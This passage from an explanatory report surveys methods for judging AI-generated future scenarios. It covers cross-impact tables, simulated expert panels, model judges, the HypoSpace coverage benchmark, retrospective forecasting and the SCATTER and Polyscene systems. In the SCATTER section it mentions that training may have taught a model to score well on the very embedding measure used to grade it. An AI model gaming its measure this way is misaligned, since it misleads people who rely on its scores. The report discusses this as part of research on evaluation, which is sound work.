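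The result depends on which drivers the experts include. If they add Egypt's shortage of foreign currency and score its influence at +3 for raising tolls and −3 for cutting them, each toll state has a support of 0, and the combination that failed now passes. An inconsistent result may therefore mean that the scenario is implausible or that the table is missing a cause.

Nobody seems to have established how accurate such tables are. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, found theoretical arguments that cross-impact analysis improves accuracy, but no empirical studies.

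The method also checks a combination of states, not the order of events that leads to it. Abdelwahed and colleagues address this by treating a narrative as an executable plan, in which the conditions for each event must hold when it happens. They point out that a language model cannot guarantee such a plan. But their method requires someone to build a planning model of the topic, and the result does not read as fluent prose.

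### A simulated panel of experts

Filling in a large table of scores takes experts a long time. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave the work to a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It played five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050, with specialities such as regulation, technology and public behaviour. Ross and Ross prompted the experts to criticise one another and not to agree too quickly. For every item, each expert stated a position before the panel recorded one agreed answer.

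The panel chose 15 drivers with three states each, which allow 3¹⁵, or more than 14 million, combinations. It also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. A program then ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps, varying the scores at random and by more where confidence was low. Varying the scores shows whether a result depends on the exact values of a few uncertain ones. In the Suez example, raising a single score from 1 to 2 would not change either verdict.

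The panel's records run to more than 250,000 words and let a reader trace any score back to an argument. But one model plays all five experts, so their judgments are not independent. If the model is wrong about how fast Germany can build power lines, all five may share the mistake and fail to challenge it. Ross and Ross note that different models could play the experts, which would help if the models make different mistakes. Their work shows that a model can complete the procedure, but it doesn't establish how plausible the scenarios are, because they report no ratings by human experts and no comparison with a real panel.

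They also warn that a consistent combination can still make an incoherent story. So before choosing a final pathway, the program checked the candidates for improvements that later reversed, implausible end states, last-minute rushes and large jumps without a credible explanation.

### Typical faults

Contradictions between steps are the easiest fault to find without specialist knowledge. For example, the canal might close completely in March and earn record tolls in April. In a long scenario the two statements may be pages apart, so the examiner can list the events by date and note the state of every driver after each one.

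The pathway that Ross and Ross selected may contain an inconsistency. Their summary places a decisive shift towards net zero in 2035, but their account of the figures has emissions flat until 2040 and changing in 2045, after policy becomes stricter. A planner would want to know what the 2035 shift consisted of if emissions stayed flat.

Invented facts are harder to identify in a scenario than in a news report, because a scenario is supposed to contain events that have not happened. In a scenario about the Suez Canal, the writer may invent a pilots' strike in 2027 but not an existing lock, because the canal has none. Raters should therefore check every statement about the present or the past against a source, as well as general claims such as how long a detour round Africa takes.

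Missing causes are easy to overlook because each step can be possible and correctly described. "Within months, traffic returned to normal" contains no error, but if the attacks are still going on, the reader needs to know why the insurers came back. In Ross and Ross's pathway, one random draw makes climate policy stricter in 2045, and another lowers public acceptance of the transition by 2050. Anyone who turns this into a story has to supply reasons for these changes, and Ross and Ross acknowledge that the causal language in their own storyline is an interpretation.

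Missing causes are the most relevant of the three faults to the critics' argument. A model could avoid contradictions by keeping track of what it has written, and avoid false facts by checking sources. But to supply a cause that fits the situation, it needs either some understanding of what drives the situation or a text by someone who had that understanding.

### Language models as judges

Experts are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model rate the scenarios instead. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rate all 8,356 scenarios on the same criteria the workers had used for a small subset.

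| Average rating out of 5 | Workers | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The averages cover different sets of scenarios, so the selection may explain part of the gap. Still, the model judge rated the scenarios both more plausible and much more familiar than the workers did, possibly because a model has processed far more text about AI at work than any one worker has read. If it also rates events as plausible because they are familiar, an examiner who uses it as a filter will keep the familiar scenarios and discard the ones planners most need.

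A model judge may also be too strict. In *HypER* (2025), which concerns research hypotheses rather than scenarios, experts consistently gave higher ratings than the judge, particularly for feasibility and clarity. *HypER* suggests that models may favour fluency over scientific plausibility, but its comparison covers only 15 examples. Together with the workplace ratings, the comparison shows that an examiner cannot correct a model judge's scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

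The best evidence for model judges comes from single sentences. *STRIVE* (2026) collected 960 human ratings of sentences written at four levels of plausibility, and the average ratings followed the intended order. When a model sorted the sentences, its agreement with people was, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.05 kappa below people's agreement with each other. But a single sentence, unlike a scenario, has no earlier steps to contradict and rarely needs a chain of causes. The study also asked how visually distinct the things described were. On one version of that task, kappa between people was only 0.277, so matching their answers would be weak evidence that a model judges well.

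Examiners often have one model write scenarios and another judge them. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different purpose, to test the safety of AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote 100 candidate scenarios for each of 16 types of risk, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored them. The researchers kept 60 per type and had human experts check a sample. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk that it gives higher scores to writing in its own style. It helps less with factual errors, because both models have probably learned from many of the same texts.

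An examiner can test which faults a judge detects by planting them in scenarios. Suppose a judge receives 60 canal scenarios, of which 20 contain a contradiction, 20 lack a cause and 20 have passed expert review. If it flags 18 of the contradictions, 6 of the missing causes and 2 of the sound scenarios, it can screen a large set for contradictions, but people still have to look for missing causes.

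## How to measure coverage when every valid answer is known

A person or model judging a set of scenarios can find faulty ones but not missing ones. Measuring coverage, the share of all valid possibilities that the set contains, requires a complete list of those possibilities. Nobody can list every way that traffic through the Suez Canal might change, so researchers measure coverage on puzzles with several correct answers, all of which a program can list.

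Chen, Lin and colleagues released a first version of *HypoSpace* in October 2025 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. *HypoSpace* uses three kinds of puzzle. In each, the model receives some observations and proposes explanations that fit them. As in scenario writing, several accounts fit the same facts, but the puzzles have fixed rules, and a program can check every proposal.

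### Three kinds of puzzle

In the causal puzzles, the model proposes a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and never form a loop. The observations describe experiments in which someone disturbs one variable. The disturbance reaches every variable downstream of that variable and no others. A graph is valid if it would produce the observed results.

The block puzzles show a grid from above, so the model can tell which cells hold blocks but not how high the stacks are. Blocks cannot float. The instructions for the *HypoSpace* code describe a three-by-three grid with stacks up to three blocks high, so one occupied cell allows 3 arrangements, two allow 9 and three allow 27.

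In the genetic puzzles, the observations record whether each parent has a trait and whether the offspring has it. The model proposes a logical rule that fits them, such as "the mother has it AND the father does NOT". Harder puzzles allow more logical operators and longer rules.

### Validity, uniqueness and recovery

If a model makes N proposals for a puzzle that has M valid answers, its three scores are

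validity = valid proposals / N

uniqueness = different proposals / N

recovery = different valid proposals / M.

Recovery is another name for coverage. In most experiments, Chen and colleagues set N equal to M, so a model that gives each valid answer once scores 100 per cent on all three measures. Uniqueness counts invalid proposals too, so a model can score well on it by making many different mistakes.

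An invented puzzle has three variables: attacks on ships, the ships' insurance and their route. The only observation is that both insurance and route change when attacks begin. No arrow can lead back to the attacks, because that would create a loop. If no arrow connects insurance and route, the attacks must affect both directly, which gives one graph. If insurance affects the route, the attacks must affect insurance directly and may or may not also affect the route directly, which gives two graphs. If the route affects insurance, there are two more, so M is 5.

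| Valid graph | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Separate effects | attacks → insurance, attacks → route |
| Insurance first | attacks → insurance → route |
| Insurance first, plus direct effect | attacks → insurance → route, attacks → route |
| Route first | attacks → route → insurance |
| Route first, plus direct effect | attacks → route → insurance, attacks → insurance |

Suppose a model makes five proposals. It gives "insurance first" twice, "separate effects" once and "insurance first, plus direct effect" once. Its last proposal has only an arrow from attacks to insurance, which is invalid because the attacks would not change the route. Validity is 4/5. Uniqueness is also 4/5, since only one proposal is a repeat. Recovery is 3/5 because the model found three of the five valid answers, missing those in which insurers withdraw after the ships have left.

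A second observation can shorten the list. If insurers once withdrew for an unrelated reason and the ships kept to their route, both graphs in which insurance affects the route are wrong, and three valid graphs remain.

### How much coverage to expect from repeated draws

Recovery can be low even if every proposal is valid, because some answers may be much more probable than others. Suppose that the draws are independent and that the model gives valid answer i with probability pᵢ. One draw misses that answer with probability 1 − pᵢ, and all N draws miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The answer therefore turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Adding these probabilities for all M answers gives

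expected number of different valid answers = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ],

and dividing by M gives the expected recovery.

If a puzzle has 100 valid answers, each with a probability of 0.01, a model that makes 100 draws is expected to give 100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 63, different answers. If five answers instead share 95 per cent of the probability equally, and the other 95 share the rest equally, each common answer has a probability of 0.19 and each rare one about 0.0005. The five common answers are almost certain to turn up in 100 draws. Each rare one has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing, which adds 4.9 answers on average. The expected number of different answers is then about 10 instead of 63, although every draw is valid in both cases.

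Drawing more answers increases coverage only slowly. The model that mostly repeats five answers would need about 1,800 draws to produce 63 different answers, while the model that picks evenly needs 100.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model with a peaked distribution will inevitably have poor coverage for any realistic number of draws. This holds for independent draws, but a model that can see its earlier answers can avoid repeating them.

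### Whether the models saw their earlier proposals

Chen and colleagues describe their procedure in two ways. In one passage they draw independent samples from a fixed prompt, while in others each proposal depends on a history of the earlier ones. Only the second description fits the results. In the block puzzles with 27 valid answers, 27 independent draws would recover about 64 per cent of the answers on average, even if every answer were equally probable, and the probability that all 27 would differ is about 1 in 40 billion. GPT-5 recovered 98.8 per cent and Grok-4 recovered 99.8 per cent.

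The models must therefore have had their earlier proposals in the prompt, even when they repeated themselves. Chen and colleagues do call their standard procedure "memory-based" in one comparison. Their test is similar to asking for another answer each turn, so the formula for independent draws does not explain the scores.

### Results by model and difficulty

The table lists each model's validity and then its recovery, in per cent, at the hardest level of each standard task. The first five are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

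| Model | Causal graphs | Blocks | Genetic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 65 / 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 100 / 95 | 52 / 47 |
| Grok-4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 41 / 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 / 80 | 99 / 85 | 41 / 36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59 / 51 | 62 / 49 | 37 / 24 |
| GPT-4o | 73 / 7 | 19 / 14 | 68 / 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 / 2 | 11 / 6 | 67 / 11 |

On average, the reasoning models recovered 86 per cent of the causal graphs, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 recovered 4.5 per cent. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because those two models date from 2024 and all the reasoning models from 2025. Claude Opus 4 also did far worse than the other reasoning models.

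Validity alone is a poor measure of coverage. In the hardest genetic puzzles, more of GPT-4o's proposals were valid than of GPT-5's, but GPT-4o recovered less than a third as many rules because it kept repeating itself. In the hardest causal puzzles, only 23 per cent of GPT-4o's proposals were distinct.

The models recovered a smaller share of the rules as the genetic puzzles became harder. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recovered every rule at the lowest level, 72 per cent at the middle level and just under half at the highest. GPT-4o fell from 38 to 27 to 14 per cent. But a smaller share of the best models' answers were valid on harder puzzles, so the drop in recovery can't be attributed solely to a failure to look for alternatives.

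Larger puzzles separate the two problems better. Chen and colleagues gave the three strongest models causal puzzles with 160 valid graphs and block puzzles with 125 valid arrangements. Every proposal was valid, but the models found a smaller share of the valid answers than they had on smaller puzzles.

| Model | 160 graphs | 125 arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 65% |
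| Grok-4 | 58% | 79% |

Independent draws from equally probable answers would find about 63 per cent of them in both cases. Grok-4 found a smaller share of the graphs, even though its earlier proposals were presumably in the prompt. But GPT-5 found about 114 different correct graphs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model can only restate one answer in different words.

Other sampling settings made little difference. When Chen and colleagues varied the temperature between 0.2 and 1.0 on the hardest genetic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery stayed between 46 and 50 per cent. Tripling the number of proposals changed recovery by −1.4 points for GPT-4o, +1.8 for Claude Opus 4 and −9.9 for Gemini. Extra proposals cannot lower recovery within a single run, so Gemini's drop must come from differences between runs or puzzles. The comparison is too noisy to show that more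 proposals don't help.

### The yeast genes

Chen and colleagues also tried a case with real data on six related yeast genes, taken from a 2016 study. Biologists had switched off each gene alone and seven pairs of genes together, and recorded whether the cells survived. A program listed every logical rule compatible with these results. Each added pair shortened the list, and the pair that shortened it most was one where losing both genes killed the cells but losing either one did not.

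GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered every rule. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only valid proposals and recovered 85.7 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave no valid proposals, although 57 to 86 per cent of their proposals were distinct.

The introduction to *HypoSpace* describes this case as having more than 100 valid hypotheses and showing the same collapse as the puzzles. But every score is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven valid hypotheses to find. If so, two models found all seven and two found six, which is weak evidence of collapse. The three models that scored zero had a different problem, because they could not find even one rule that fitted the data.

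### Simple answers and stratified decoding

Models tended to miss the more complex answers. In the hardest causal puzzles, Claude Opus 4 recovered 71 per cent of the graphs with up to three arrows and 36 per cent of those with more. In the hardest genetic puzzles, no model recovered any rule with four or five operators.

Chen and colleagues tried to correct this with stratified decoding, which means asking separately for answers at each level of complexity. The model first proposes rules with no operators, then rules with exactly one, and so on, while avoiding its earlier proposals. The percentages they report fit a single genetic puzzle with 78 valid rules, 29 of them with more than three operators. Converted into counts, the results are:

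| Model | Rules found, standard | Rules found, stratified | Complex rules among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 22 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 26 | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Under the standard procedure, no model found a complex rule. Stratified decoding helped four of the seven models find at least one, but the total found by all seven fell from 124 rules to 115. Chen and colleagues also used the answer key to divide the proposals among the levels according to how many valid rules each contained, which nobody could do for an open question.

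Some of the missing rules may not be worth finding. The program treats two rules as the same if they differ only in the order, grouping or repetition of their parts, but it does not test whether they always give the same result. It counts "x AND (x OR y)" and "x" as different rules, even though the first is true exactly when x is true. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so only 2⁴ = 16 rules can differ in their results, and many of the 78 valid rules must be equivalent to others. Most scientists would choose the shorter of two equivalent rules, so it is reasonable for a model to give only that one.

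Chen and colleagues count such rules separately because they want to count mechanisms as well as results. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which introduces another benchmark with several solutions per problem, decides what to count for each task. In its algebra problems, two routes to the same answer count as two solutions, while in its graph-colouring problems only a different answer counts. Planners would count a new route to the same outcome as a new scenario only if the added steps help cause the outcome.

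### What low recovery shows

A model may recover few answers because it cannot apply the puzzle's rules, in which case many of its proposals should break them. This probably explains Llama 3.3's results on the blocks, where only 11 per cent of its proposals were valid at the hardest level. It cannot explain the three strongest models' results on the larger puzzles, where all their proposals obeyed the rules.

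The model may instead be able to give the other answers but strongly prefer one. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested this with four open models on 72 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, five items had to take five different values, and a list of exclusions left two, four or six solutions. They sent each puzzle 32 times, in separate requests. In puzzles with six solutions, a model's most common answer made up between 58 and 72 per cent of its valid responses, compared with 26 per cent if it had chosen evenly.

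Hou and Tang then added facts that ruled out every solution except one. On average, the models gave the remaining solution 95 to 100 per cent of the time, even when it had made up only 4 to 10 per cent of their free responses. A solution's low frequency therefore did not mean that the models were unable to produce it. The added facts also made the puzzle easier, as Hou and Tang point out, so success does not show that a model had considered the solution before.

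The preferred answer depended partly on the wording of the puzzle. The models often answered as if they had tried the values in the order the prompt listed them and stopped at the first complete solution. When Hou and Tang reversed this order, the share of responses that gave the newly favoured solution rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. When they shuffled the presentation between requests, the effective share of solutions in use rose by 26 to 42 points, and validity fell by at most 3 points. An examiner could likewise shuffle the background facts in a scenario prompt, although nobody seems to have tested this.

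A third explanation is that models keep poor track of what they have listed, which fits *HypoSpace* better because the models could see their earlier proposals. To list 160 graphs, a model has to work out which ones are missing as well as check each new one. Chen and colleagues looked for this problem in the reasoning of three models on a genetic puzzle with one observation and 40 valid rules. GPT-4o found 9 and described its list as complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok-4 found 22, and both described their lists as sufficient. A program identified these reasons for stopping by searching for key phrases, so they are only a rough guide. The 40 rules also produce at most eight different sets of results. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) likewise found that models explore a few lines of reasoning and are then too confident that their list is complete.

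*HypoSpace* includes no model newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and there seem to be no published *HypoSpace* scores for 2026 models. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of hard logic questions in Chinese, offers some evidence on newer models. Between 50 and 64 per cent of each model's errors came from listing the wrong set of cases. Most models left out valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added invalid ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception, with 23 per cent of its errors due to missing cases and 27 per cent due to extra ones. These figures are shares of errors, not error rates, and a language model classified the errors. But they suggest that incomplete lists were still a common problem in 2026. For most models, errors also became more frequent as the number of cases grew.

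Any of these explanations could apply to a model that has a theory, unless the model also breaks the rules. High recovery does not prove that a model has a theory of its own, because the researchers supplied the rules. GPT-5 showed that it could apply given rules to more than a hundred different cases. This is consistent with Zahavy's view, since he expects models to do well once someone has stated the assumptions. It is harder to reconcile with Felin and Holweg's view, because a program generates the puzzles and their full sets of answers are unlikely to be in the training data.

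### How people would score

Chen and colleagues did not test people. Someone with pencil and paper could probably list all 27 block arrangements by writing the heights in order, from 1-1-1 and 1-1-2 up to 3-3-3. Listing 160 causal graphs this way would take hours, and most people would make mistakes or give up. A programmer would have a computer do it, as the researchers did, and a language model that can run code could do the same. A fair comparison would have to give people and models the same tools and the same number of proposals.

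Hou and Tang cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which people only had to give one solution to puzzles that had three to eight. People's answers were more diverse than models' answers, and different models' answers resembled one another more than different people's did. This result concerns variety across a group, not how complete one person's list would be.

### Questions whose possibilities nobody can list

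Recovery has no direct equivalent for a question about the Suez Canal because M is unknown. One way to test part of such a question would be to give a model a cross-impact table like the one for attacks, tolls and routes, preferably a larger one, and count how many of the consistent combinations the model finds. This would measure coverage exactly, but only of the possibilities that the table allows, so the score wouldn't show whether the table's makers had forgotten a cause.

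Another option is to build an artificial world and hide the answers in it. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) does this with data that contain planted mechanisms. It measures the share of planted mechanisms that a system finds and uses interventions to check whether the system's other proposals are also true. An examiner could similarly write a simulation of a canal with a dozen ways for traffic to collapse and ask a model to find them. Unlike in the logic puzzles, the proposals are partly in ordinary language, so a language model has to decide whether each one matches a planted mechanism, and its mistakes make the measure less accurate.

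Without a list of every valid answer or an artificial world, coverage becomes a matter of opinion. *Before the Action* (2026) scores sets of hypotheses on breadth, meaning how many distinct mechanisms, risks or causal pathways they cover, counting only those the background material supports. Breadth is closer to what planners need than a full count of valid answers, because four scenarios with different causes may help them more than a hundred minor variants. But a rater who has not thought of a possibility cannot notice that it is missing. Later events can expose an omission only if the missing possibility comes true.

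New scenarios can become rare long before an examiner has drawn them all. In the example with five favourite answers, some 90 of the 100 valid answers are still missing after a hundred draws, yet the next draw has only about a 5 per cent chance of giving a new one. Before treating a set as complete, the examiner should change the prompt, for instance by shuffling the facts or ruling out the causes already given, and check whether new scenarios appear.

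## How to check scenarios against what later happened

Nobody can list all the possibilities for an open question, but we can later see which one happened. In a retrospective test, the examiner picks a past date, gives the model only what people could know on that date, and asks for a set of scenarios. The examiner then checks whether the set contains the events that followed.

Suppose the date is 1 November 2023 and the question is what could happen to traffic through the Suez Canal over the next six months. In mid-December, container lines began leaving the Red Sea after attacks on ships. Before reading the scenarios, the examiner writes down what counts as a match. A scenario in which the lines leave because Egypt raised its tolls has the right outcome but the wrong cause, so the examiner should score outcome and cause separately.

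### What a match is worth

Only one of many possible outcomes happens, so a single match is weak evidence that a set of scenarios is good. Suppose a good set has an 80 per cent chance of including what happens, and a poor set has a 30 per cent chance. One match then multiplies the odds that a set is good by only 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The difference is much clearer over twenty unrelated questions, where good sets would include what happened about 16 times and poor sets about 6 times.

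The examiner can't subtract points for scenarios that never come true, so a model can improve its score by writing more of them. If each scenario has an independent 2 per cent chance of matching, a set of ten has about an 18 per cent chance of containing a match, and a set of 160 has a 96 per cent chance. Vague wording also raises the score, because "tension in the region disrupts trade" would match events in almost any year.

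The examiner can limit both problems by fixing the number of scenarios and requiring each to state who does what and by when. The examiner can also compare the scenarios with events from a different period. If scenarios written for 2023 match the events of 2016 as often as those of 2023, they are too general to count as foresight. For another baseline, someone can compile a list of the same length from past disruptions, without studying the situation.

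### Leakage in tests about the past

A test on past events avoids leakage from a model's training data only if the events happened after those data end, and outsiders often don't know when that is. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models to answer open questions about the news. Alibaba has published no cutoff date for these models, and the models gave inconsistent dates when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The researchers therefore treated the models' release in April 2025 as the cutoff and tested them on events from May to August 2025.

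Background material can leak the outcome too. A search engine limited to articles from before a set date may return pages that publishers updated later, and its ranking may reflect what turned out to be important. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and left out everything from the last month before each outcome.

Questions can also leak the answer. The researchers had a language model write questions from news articles, and over 40 per cent of the selected questions contained the answer even though they had instructed the model not to include it. When they trained a model on questions they had not cleaned, its forecasts got worse, possibly because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Newspapers also report some events late, so a question that seems to be about the future may already have an answer.

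The subject of a question can reveal something about what happened, even if the wording doesn't. Someone who asks in 2026 what could have disrupted Red Sea shipping in late 2023 chose that subject because they know shipping was disrupted.

### Rewarding a model for validity and variety

Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, applied a retrospective test to hundreds of questions. They objected that most forecasting systems give only the most probable outcome, and they developed SCATTER, a reinforcement learning method that trains models to give many possible outcomes. For each question, the model writes five answers, each containing ten hypotheses, and training favours the answers with above-average rewards.

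The reward is the sum of three parts. The validity q of a hypothesis is its embedding similarity to the closest event that really followed, and the first part is the average validity of the ten hypotheses. The second part rewards differences within an answer:

R_within = average over all pairs of (1 − similarity of i and j) × √(qᵢ × qⱼ).

The third part rewards an answer for valid hypotheses that the other four answers lack. Like the second part, it shrinks when validity is low, so the model gets little reward for hypotheses that are distinct but invalid.

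An invented example with two hypotheses per answer shows how the first two parts work together.

| Answer | Validity part | Difference part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one hypothesis, q = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Two hypotheses, both q = 0.8, similarity 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 1.12 |
| One with q = 0.8, one irrelevant with q = 0.2, similarity 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.86 |

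If only validity is scored, two different valid hypotheses score no higher than two copies of one. Adding a score for variety gives a higher total to answers that are both valid and varied.

Each model wrote ten hypotheses in each of 16 rounds, or 160 per question. The questions came from two collections of real events, with 456 from OpenForecast and 90 from OpenEP. Chang and colleagues counted a question as a hit if at least one hypothesis matched an event that followed. They checked for matches in two ways, using a language model as judge and an embedding similarity above 0.8. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 3B on OpenForecast. Its last column converts the paper's percentages of distinct, valid hypotheses into counts.

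| Training | Hits, model judge | Hits, embedding | Distinct hypotheses out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 25.9% | 20.6% | 8 |
| Sample answers only | 23.7% | 24.6% | 11 |
| Sample answers, then validity reward | 25.7% | 27.9% | 1.4 |
| Sample answers, then full SCATTER | 30.3% | 41.9% | 15 |
| SCATTER without the weighting by validity | 19.3% | 24.6% | 28 |

The model rewarded only for validity produced just one or two different ideas across its 160 hypotheses. In a single round of ten hypotheses, it had the best score from the judge, 11.8 per cent compared with 8.6 for SCATTER. Over all 16 rounds, SCATTER overtook it because SCATTER's later rounds added more new ideas. The loss of variety fits the argument in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising reward can by itself cause collapse. The model in the last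 row wrote the most varied hypotheses but, according to the judge, hit the fewest events.

The size of SCATTER's advantage is less certain. The judge found hits on 138 questions instead of 118, a much smaller gain than the embedding score suggests. Chang and colleagues used the same embedding model for training and scoring, so the training may partly have taught the model to score well on that measure. When they rescored the same output with two other embedding models, SCATTER's hit rate was 18.6 per cent with one and 64.0 per cent with the other. It beat the other forms of training both times, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages. The count of distinct hypotheses also depends on a similarity cutoff, which the paper's text gives as 0.4, although the main results match 0.6. At 0.4, SCATTER's count falls from 15 to between 3 and 4, still more than three times that of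 the validity reward.

On OpenEP, which the researchers had not used for training, the judge's count of Qwen's hits rose from 29 to 32 of the 90 questions, but its count for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B fell from 30 to 23. Chang and colleagues also selected a set of hard questions that GPT-4o mini had failed in every round, so the judge's score for it on that set was necessarily zero. They report that the untrained models beat GPT-4o mini on these questions, and they suggest that safety training had made it too conventional.

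In one published example, the question, dated 5 July 2024, is what to expect from the dialogue between Hungary's prime minister Viktor Orbán and Vladimir Putin. One of the three correct answers is that the two men met, which the question strongly implies. None of SCATTER's ten hypotheses mentions Putin. Several repeat the background text, for example that Orbán calls the war urgent. Such sentences can be close in meaning to real news without being about the future.

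The test events date from January 2024 onwards, after the training cutoffs of October to December 2023 that Chang and colleagues list for their models. However, Alibaba and Meta released the two small models in September 2024. If we go by release dates, as Chandak and colleagues did, only events from the last months of 2024 are certain to have come after those models' training data. Any leakage would have helped all versions of the same model, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between the training methods.

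The models are also small and old. Most of the experiments used models with 3 billion parameters, and a check with 7 billion gave similar results on OpenForecast. For about 70 per cent of the OpenForecast questions, the judge found no match among SCATTER's 160 hypotheses, but this is weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026. The experiment shows that training can destroy or restore variety in predicted outcomes. It doesn't test whether a model can write complete scenarios, because the hypotheses are usually single sentences that give an outcome without the steps leading to it.

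### Searching a hand-written model

Polyscene, the scenario generator that Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, works without a language model. The researchers supplied an explicit theory of the domain by writing down which actors exist, what each wants, which events are possible, and what each event requires and changes. A program then searches for chains of events that follow these rules.

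The actors in the main case study are China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Its 65 types of event are based on a standard classification of news about states. Each pair of countries is neutral, tense, hostile or at war, and most events move a pair one step along that scale. An actor's move must serve its own aims, respond to a move against it, or prepare for a later move that does either. Two countries can go to war only after one has put pressure on the other, and a country can put pressure only on one it has some connection with.

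A script reconstructs the starting situation on 1 January 2021 from the previous week's news and from tables of borders, alliances and sanctions. The program then finds every combination of wars that a chain of up to five events can reach, and returns one scenario for each. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of war and peace. Only eight could be reached in up to five events and passed all the rules.

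| Wars at the end of the scenario | Wars among these that happened by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Iran–Israel |
| Iran–United States | Iran–United States |
| Iran–Ukraine | None |
| Russia–United States | None |
| Russia–Ukraine | Russia–Ukraine |
| Iran–Israel, Iran–United States | Both |
| Iran–Ukraine, Iran–United States | Iran–United States |
| Iran–United States, Russia–United States | Iran–United States |

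Three of the 15 pairs went to war in those five years, and all three are among the five pairs that fight in these scenarios. The probability that five pairs picked at random would include all three is (5 × 4 × 3) / (15 × 14 × 13), or about 2 per cent. But an informed guess is a fairer baseline. Iran was set as hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States at the start of the script. An analyst who listed those three pairs and added Russia and Ukraine, in conflict since Russia took Crimea in 2014, would have found the same three wars with four guesses.

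Some of the chains of events are odd. In the scenario that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support, although the starting data classify Iran as hostile to Ukraine. In another, the United States asks Iran for help against Russia. The rules allow these steps, but an expert on the region would probably reject them, so a scenario that follows explicit rules is consistent with those rules but may still be implausible.

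The canal case study is smaller, with 17 types of event. It covers how a disruption would affect a European manufacturer that gets its parts from Asia through the Suez Canal. The set has three outcomes: the canal is closed, container lines have diverted, or both. These cover the blockage of March 2021, when the canal was closed and some ships went round Africa, and the diversion from the Red Sea that began in December 2023.

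Polyscene's scenario gives the wrong cause for the diversion, though. In it, something blocks the canal, the shipping lines divert, and the authorities then clear the blockage. The model does include attacks on ships, the real cause, but the program counts two chains of events with the same outcome as one scenario and returns only one of them.

The set also misses the production stops of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted work at European plants because parts or materials were late. In the model, a manufacturer stops production only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which exceeds the limit of five events. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a larger limit could reach this outcome, but they counted no additional outcomes for the canal with six or seven events, so the limit would have to exceed seven. In a separate case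 study of the Panama Canal, the set omits the shipping company Maersk's decision to move some cargo across Panama by rail when drought restricted the canal, because the model contains no railway.

### How far hindsight shaped the rules

Polyscene can't recall the wars from training data, but the people who wrote its rules knew about them. To limit the effect of this hindsight, they based the events in the shipping model on literature from before 2021 and used news from 2020 to set the thresholds for war and hostility. They don't count the 2021 blockage of the canal as a success, because they used it to set the threshold for a closed route. The result also doesn't seem to depend on the limit of five events, since a limit of four already produces a scenario for each of the five warring pairs.

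Hindsight probably affected the choice of cases more than it affected the rules. The six countries include every party to the three wars but leave out Armenia and Azerbaijan, though the authors used their 2020 war to set a threshold. The four shipping routes are the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the Strait of Hormuz and the port of Baltimore. Few people would have put Baltimore on that list in January 2021, three years before a ship brought down its Key Bridge and closed the port.

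The standard for a match was also looser than the model's. At the start, a pair counts as being at war only if the news records at least 280 uses of force in each direction within a week. In the later check, an exchange of strikes over two days was enough. No equivalent news count was available for the later years, but the looser definition makes it easier to find that a war happened.

Abdelwahed and colleagues say the comparison is an illustration, not a standalone test. Their script could support a stronger test because it accepts other countries and dates. Someone who had not seen the results could choose twenty groups of countries at random, run the unchanged rules on each, and count matches and misses.

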